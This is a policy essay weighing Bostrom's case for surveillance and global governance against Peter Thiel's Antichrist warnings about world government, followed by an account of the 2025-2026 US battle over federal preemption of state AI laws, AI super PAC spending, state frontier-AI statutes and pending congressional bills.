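In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. Balls cannot be put back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

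Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. They could not have kept the secret for long, and some of the people who learned it would have destroyed cities.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. (By the WHO's estimate, Covid-19 killed about 0.2% in its first two years.)

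The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so that many act from self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it.

| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about |
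|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual causes it |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking before a rival does |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment that seemed worth the risk destroys the planet by accident |

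Biological risks fall mainly under type 1. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would survive if it were a small nuclear bomb, but a single team could kill billions if it were a germ that needed only one release. If 500 teams had the skill and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of using it in any year, the chance of a release within five years would be about 92%.

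Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

### Bostrom's four remedies

Bostrom considers restricting technology "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy, because stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would have scientists think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines but encourage them to work on monitoring outbreaks.

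He also expects little from efforts to change people's motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a given weapon would require one destructive person or many thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the possibilities span three to six powers of ten, a factor of two covers 5% to 10% of that range.

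The remaining options are policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the feed and alerts an officer to suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Global governance would be necessary because a germ released in one lax country would reach all the others. Bostrom notes that people who want dangerous materials can already "shop around" for weaker rules. If a single misuse could kill billions, he writes, a state that respected its citizens' privacy and so refused to monitor them would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

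Bostrom has serious reservations. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and could make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better system. Even an unused surveillance system would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism", though he hopes that requiring several independent bodies to approve its use would reduce the danger. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He suggests starting with partial measures such as customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, background checks in some laboratories and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention.

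Other passages give a libertarian good reason for alarm. Bostrom doubts that governments can wait for a black ball to appear before they build surveillance, because building it takes years and the warning might last only hours or days. He also writes that a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough for his argument.

### Thiel's answer

Thiel frames his case around the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules the world before its end in Christian prophecy. He told the Hoover Institution (2024) that the Antichrist could be a person, an ideology or a system, and he leaves open how literally to take the Bible. Readers who don't share his religion can restate most of the argument in secular terms.

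Thiel begins with two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic leader takes over the world. Neither novelist really explains why people let him. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing reason, because a leader who talked constantly about Armageddon could win consent for almost anything by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul.

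Once established, a world state would have no rival to check it. "There would be no outside left," Thiel said. He expects high taxes, because nobody could leave to avoid them, and compares the result to "East Germany with no escape". Enforcing a worldwide ban on dangerous AI would require monitoring every keystroke.

Thiel grants that many new technologies are dangerous but thinks it even more dangerous to stop developing them. When an economy stops growing, one person can gain only if another loses, and he expects politics to then become nastier and more totalitarian. So he considers both catastrophe and world government real threats, and wants people to look for a way to avoid both. If they have to choose which to worry about, he says it should be world government, because almost nobody worries about it.

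Thiel was blunter in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he named tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions as defining features of an "Antichrist-like system". He also called Bostrom, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science."

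Thiel then wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe. *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in *First Things*, traces the Antichrist through four works of fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. The Japanese comic *One Piece* takes place after such a government has ruled for eight centuries and suppressed technology that might threaten it. Thiel and Wolfe prefer *One Piece* because it shows what happens long after a world government takes power.

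*The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026, is mostly about theology. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed the world was ending and saw signs of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through an ethic shared by all religions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents the essay as an attack on people who would regulate technology and the climate. That reading fits Thiel's lectures, but the essay doesn't discuss regulation and mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

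### What Bostrom did not write

At Hoover, the interviewer Peter Robinson read out a sentence by Bostrom that called for "effective global governance" to deal with "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". Bostrom's original sentence doesn't list these threats and concerns problems of international coordination in general, but the difference changes the meaning very little.

Thiel's own paraphrases are less accurate. Bostrom wrote that strong policing and global governance together would make it safe to *continue* scientific and technological development, whereas Thiel describes him as arguing for world government "to stop science". Thiel also told Hoover that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people not to hold too diverse a set of views. Bostrom was concerned with diverse motives, and he judged that changing them would give only very partial protection.

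The two men therefore agree more than Thiel's lectures suggest. Both consider permanent stagnation a disaster and fear that a world government could become a tyranny nobody could remove. They disagree about whether its protection might be worth that danger.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose the risk of a civilisation-wrecking catastrophe is 0.1% a year. Over a century that comes to about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). If a world state halved the yearly risk, the total would fall to 4.9%, a saving of about 4.6 percentage points. The state would be worth having only if

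points saved > added chance of lasting tyranny × how bad the tyranny is,

where a badness of 1 means as bad as the catastrophe. If the two were equally bad, the world state could add at most 4.6 points to the chance of tyranny. The table shows how the limit changes with other assumptions.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Risk over a century | Risk if a world state halves the yearly figure | Most added tyranny risk worth accepting, if tyranny is half as bad | The same, if tyranny is twice as bad |
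|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 9.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1% | 63.4% | 39.4% | 48 points | 12 points |

Nobody knows which row is right. If the middle one is, Thiel has the stronger argument, because an authority with overwhelming force and cameras on everyone would surely have more than a one-in-twenty chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If the yearly risk were 1%, people who valued their freedom might reasonably accept the authority anyway.

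The relevant risk is how much a world government would add to the chance of tyranny, since states can become tyrannies without one. Bostrom points out that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. This is possible, but one could defend nearly any new power the same way.

Narrow measures fare much better in this calculation. Reducing the 0.1% risk by a tenth would lower the total risk over the century by 0.9 percentage points. If screening DNA orders achieved that, it would be well worth doing, because it gives officials so little power over people who aren't buying DNA.

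### Does fear lead to a world state?

Several events since 1945 have tested Thiel's claim about fear. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Bostrom observes that decades of Cold War fear produced only limited disarmament, although getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Covid-19 caused widespread fear, yet the treaty that followed denies the WHO's staff any power to order a lockdown.

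Fear has done far more to strengthen national governments than to bring about a world government. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which Thiel cites as a cause of financial surveillance. He plausibly describes how frightened people give up their freedom, but in most of the examples they gave it up to their own state.

Treaties haven't usually grown into governments either. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and the parties restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the protocol. But the protocol has no police force, and its powers have never extended much beyond those chemicals and their substitutes. Countries can also leave treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

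The European Union is the best evidence for Thiel's side. Six countries agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951, and EU members now accept a court whose rulings override national law. Few voters in 1951 could have expected that. But this took decades of further treaties, which every member had to ratify, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. A world body that grew this way would worry Thiel more, since a country that left it would have no other bloc to trade with.

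Thiel's complaint about money is also stronger than his critics admit. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and foreign banks report American customers' accounts because the US government threatens to withhold 30% of certain payments to banks that don't. Hardly anyone can escape this by moving. But one powerful country imposed it without a world authority, so defeating treaties would not remove the danger. Thiel partly acknowledged this when he told the Hoover Institution that the United States is "ground zero" both of globalisation and of resistance to its bad forms.

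The evidence that democracy depends on economic growth is mixed. Germany turned to Hitler during a depression, but Japan has remained a democracy through slow growth since the early 1990s, and China grew faster than almost any country in history without becoming one. A rule against a few dangerous experiments also wouldn't stop growth. Thiel's argument applies to a general ban on technology, which Bostrom also opposes.

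### The missing third way

Thiel doesn't say what the third way is. In the lectures he declined to offer a "systematic formula", according to *Reason*, and told the audience to think for themselves. *Voyages* ends with the hope that Eiichiro Oda will reveal "a narrow, third way" in his unfinished manga *One Piece*.

Thiel came closest to proposing a policy at Hoover, where he said that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they will pay attention to the terms. This is sensible advice for any treaty, and it implies that some treaties are acceptable. But it doesn't help with a germ that 500 teams could make. Bostrom's partial measures are closer to a third way than anything Thiel has proposed.

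Lichtenberg calls Thiel's theory too convenient, because his Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate his investments. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, whose software lets organisations combine and search large collections of data. Its customers include the American immigration enforcement agency, the Israeli military and England's health service, and governments provided about 55% of its revenue in 2024. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful.

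Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but Bostrom's Panopticon would need the kind of data analysis that Palantir sells. Thiel could say that strengthening separate countries is the opposite of building one world state. But if every large country had such tools, a future world authority would only have to connect them. Bostrom thought domestic surveillance was growing faster than global governance, so someone who fears a total state should be at least as worried about Palantir's customers as about the United Nations. Thiel's comments on secret agencies don't suggest that he is. In the lectures he praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s for being a "rogue thing" outside the State Department's control.

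### Catholic critics and Thiel's defenders

Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, a few streets from the Vatican. The Catholic universities initially linked to the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the visit to a "theological regime change", as e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reported. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro objected that, in Thiel's scheme, any attempt to regulate AI or set up a global body becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist", according to Yuin Labs' *Termites*.

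Spadaro's objection applies even if Thiel is right about the danger. Someone who thinks a proposed inspectorate is too strong can suggest limits on its powers, but has no reason to discuss such details if they think it serves the Antichrist.

The theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) argues in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon isn't a biblical dilemma, because in the Bible the Antichrist brings Armageddon about. (The *katechon* is St Paul's name for whatever holds the Antichrist back.) This objection applies more to the essays than to Thiel, who told Hoover that the world state would come first, fail, and end in Armageddon anyway. It is harder to answer Farrow's practical question of whether deregulation combined with "total surveillance by data-hungry companies such as Palantir" can keep a society free.

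Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) disputes Thiel's use of Benedict, saying he misunderstands the late pope. Critics have a strong argument in Benedict's 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, which called for "a true world political authority", provided it was limited by law and left decisions to smaller bodies where possible. Thiel and Wolfe quote an earlier encyclical but not this one. The Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Desacralize the katechon do not create empires* describes a similar aim, a unity of nations that need not become a centralised world state. Thiel had already answered this idea at Hoover, where he said that control of nuclear weapons or the climate would have to be held at the top, whatever the constitution promised to towns and provinces.

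Thiel's defenders mostly ask for patience with his method. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with him, argues that people need simple models to think about hard problems, and that old religious texts provide some. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale also warns that the United States, which he sees as a barrier to a world state, could become one, a significant concession given that Palantir helped equip the American government. On the narrower question of what Benedict believed, VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Thiel and Wolfe have proved their case.

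### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to describe a middle position in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), written soon after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but argued that some inventions favour attackers and others defenders, and that people should deliberately speed up the defensive ones. He called this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. It resembles Bostrom's differential development, with a stronger preference for defences that don't put one authority in charge.

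For pandemics, Buterin recommends better ventilation and air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, early detection and faster vaccines. If each person with a new disease infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (3^10). If cleaner air halved transmission, the figure would be about 58 (1.5^10). Nobody would have to identify the attacker or monitor laboratories, and the same filters would work against colds and flu.

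This is the most attractive proposal in the debate, but clean air does little against a germ that spreads by touch or in food. Because an office's filters also protect people who never enter it, owners will install too few unless governments subsidise or require them. Bostrom had also warned that speeding up defences fails if attackers have a lasting advantage.

Buterin ran into that limit with AI. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he preferred to make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. Although he distrusts central power, he suggested a worldwide control in case liability proved too weak. Large AI computers would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. The permission would apply to every machine or none, so the bodies could not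 use it against a particular company or country.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments are asking for much less than that. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

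The announcement fits one part of Thiel's theory quite well, the pattern of talking about catastrophe and then promising safety. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed international coordination in response.

The proposed agreement looks nothing like the state he fears, though. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the United States or China could block the compact, or sign it and ignore it. Independent checks on AI developers would not require anyone to wear a camera. Burnham wants the international principles to come before a dedicated British law on AI, so for now Britain would be asking other countries to accept standards it hasn't enacted.

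A libertarian could still watch for changes that would bring such an agreement closer to a world state. The most worrying would be a ban on leaving, the power to punish individuals directly, or its own taxes and armed forces. Bostrom would object that the agreement is too weak, since the country with the most dangerous laboratory could refuse to join.

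## The campaign to block state laws on AI

Long before Britain proposed its compact, technology investors in the United States were trying to stop states from passing laws on AI. Adam Thierer, the policy scholar who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, had suggested a way to do this in 2024, when he was at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would bar states from regulating AI.

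### Ten years, then five, then 99 to 1

House Republicans put a ban of this kind into Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to text quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The ban also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include software that sorts job applications. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, after members exempted state laws with criminal penalties, as the privacy association IAPP reported. The bill included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

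Senate Republicans were using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of funding. States that wanted more money from a $42 billion broadband programme would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

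The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it had no chance. But the opposition was broad, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in December.

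### Trump's order against the states

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and told it to deny states with those laws part of their broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure.

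The list was due on 11 March 2026 but had not appeared by May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). Even without the list, the threat had some effect. Louisiana legislators halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's BEAD funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia instead campaigned against money from the technology industry and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

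In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the case, and had repealed it by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

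In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This support is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance, reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

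### Four donors and several officials

The campaign's main election group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. By the end of March 2026, its lead committee had raised $75.5 million, $75 million of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

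It has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to the tracking project Citation Needed. Before the March primary in Texas, the Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for a congressional candidate, Chris Gober. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but never mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination, but voting for him was hardly an endorsement of a position on AI regulation.

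A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules, and much of its money also comes from the industry. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit, and that its chief executive and researchers gave to the super PACs themselves. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's gifts on elections. By Gage's count, groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, while Leading the Future's side, which wanted less regulation and also had rich donors, spent $27.9 million.

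The campaign also had allies inside the government. David Sacks was Trump's AI adviser when Trump signed the order. Sriram Krishnan had left Andreessen's firm to advise the White House on AI, and Michael Kratsios, once chief of staff at Thiel's investment company, had become Trump's science adviser. The order gives Sacks's office a role in choosing which state laws to challenge or list and which grants to restrict. It also assigns his office and Kratsios's to draft the bill that would override state laws. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, since Trump may have hired these advisers because he already agreed with them.

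### Fifty sets of rules, and China

Advocates of federal override argue first that companies can't cope with a patchwork of laws. States enacted 145 laws related to AI in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. If each state had its own law and each cost $50,000 a year to comply with, the total would be $2.5 million. That could ruin a start-up but would be only 0.5% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million. New York's law and the main duties in California's apply only to developers above that size. The patchwork argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which also covered businesses that merely used AI software.

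Overriding the states also centralises power, which libertarians usually oppose. The Center for American Progress used the argument libertarians usually make, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" that could discover which rules work. Cochrane (2025) made the conservative version of the complaint in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*. Thierer himself had praised competition between countries over genetic tests.

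Advocates reply that a large state can govern people who live outside it. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* gives their argument that companies would have to design products around the most restrictive state's law. Texans would then live under rules made in California, where they can't vote. On this view, a federal ban on state rules only stops one state from interfering with trade among the others, without giving Washington new control over anyone's life. The Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce in large part to prevent such interference.

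This argument is a good answer to a state law that dictates how a model must behave everywhere, but a weak one to a law about how Colorado employers choose staff, or to a duty to publish a safety plan, which places almost no burden on Texans. It also supports the 2025 moratorium better than it supports Trump's order, under which federal officials identify state laws they dislike, may punish states for keeping them, and may write a national disclosure rule.

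The second argument, about China, is nationalist, not libertarian. In the order, Trump described a race "with adversaries for supremacy" and made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. Nationalists judge a rule by whether it weakens the country against its rivals, whereas libertarians consider whether it wrongs the people who live under it. Both might oppose Colorado's law, but the nationalist argument would also justify subsidies, export controls or government direction of AI laboratories if those helped to win the race. It is also not obvious that light regulation decides the race, because China makes companies register many public chatbots and complete a security assessment before releasing them, which is more than California, New York or Illinois requires.

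### What the states passed

ABC News reported that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite the order, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. Three states now have laws aimed at the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their terms.

| State law | Main duties | Takes effect |
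|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

None of these laws requires prior approval. A developer can release a model if it publishes its safety plan and reports what goes wrong, which is much closer to Thierer's default than to the FDA's. New York's penalties are also mild. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, even though its audit rule went further than the other two states had.

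### The midterms

Leading the Future's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their primary spending by Sledge's count. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry group mostly avoided close races. It entered three in the general election and lost all of them, Gage found. Of the three, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The group finished with just over $20 million unspent.

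Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups had failed and that members of Congress would now fear them less. He also thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The results seem to support both judgments. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were going to lose no matter who paid for their advertisements, and the Republicans backed by Public First mostly lost too.

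Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but they were voting on new buildings in their own districts. A person can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without wanting rules for the AI models it runs.

### Does the public want AI regulated?

Polls on AI don't support the description, often given by techno-libertarians, of regulation as something that officials and experts impose on people who never agreed to it. When Gallup asked American adults to choose between two positions in spring 2025, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing those rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published that year, 58% of the public and 56% of the AI experts questioned worried more that the government would not go far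 enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

Gallup's question is better than most because it includes a trade-off. But "safety" and "security" are attractive words, and neither question mentioned China, the burden on small companies or whether states should write the rules. Someone who wants "rules" might still dislike the RAISE Act. NBC's November exit poll is less useful. According to Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that figure combines two subjects and doesn't show which side those voters were on.

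A libertarian can coherently reply that a majority can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Thiel, who never claimed that voters agreed with him, came close to this position in 2009. But it doesn't support the campaign against state laws, because a federal override would also bind the people who voted against it.

### The bills before Congress

Each new proposal in Congress has offered the industry less protection from the states. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal duties in return. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft that would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, but would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

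Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that none of the three major proposals pending in early December would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and a bill that passes would still need Trump's signature.

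### From patients to bystanders

If an AI system would help doctors catch cancers earlier, holding it back for a year would harm patients just as holding back a drug would. That harm is a serious argument against the MONITOR Act but a weak one against the three state laws, because publishing a plan and reporting accidents need not delay a release.

Another good argument against prior approval is that no safety test for general-purpose AI models is as trusted as phase 3 trials are for drugs, so an official deciding whether to approve a model would rely much more on judgment. Developers don't have such a test either, which weakens the case for trusting them.

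The argument from consent applies only to people who choose to use AI and bear the risk themselves. An adult who asks a chatbot about an illness, knowing that it may be wrong, is much like a patient who tries an unproven drug. But a job applicant doesn't choose the software that rejects her, and a woman whose classmate uploads her photograph to a nudification app hasn't consented to that. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could include people who had never used AI. The laws in Colorado, Minnesota, California, New York and Illinois were largely meant to protect such people, so Flanigan's argument for a patient's right to take a drug gives no reason to block them.

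Exit, or moving to another state, fails for the same reason, since it doesn't protect anyone from a photograph on the internet or a germ. Liability is a better safeguard. It requires no advance permission, so it ought to appeal to Thierer's side more than the MONITOR Act does. It would also deter a leading AI company more than a small DNA supplier, because the AI company has far more to lose. But no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19.
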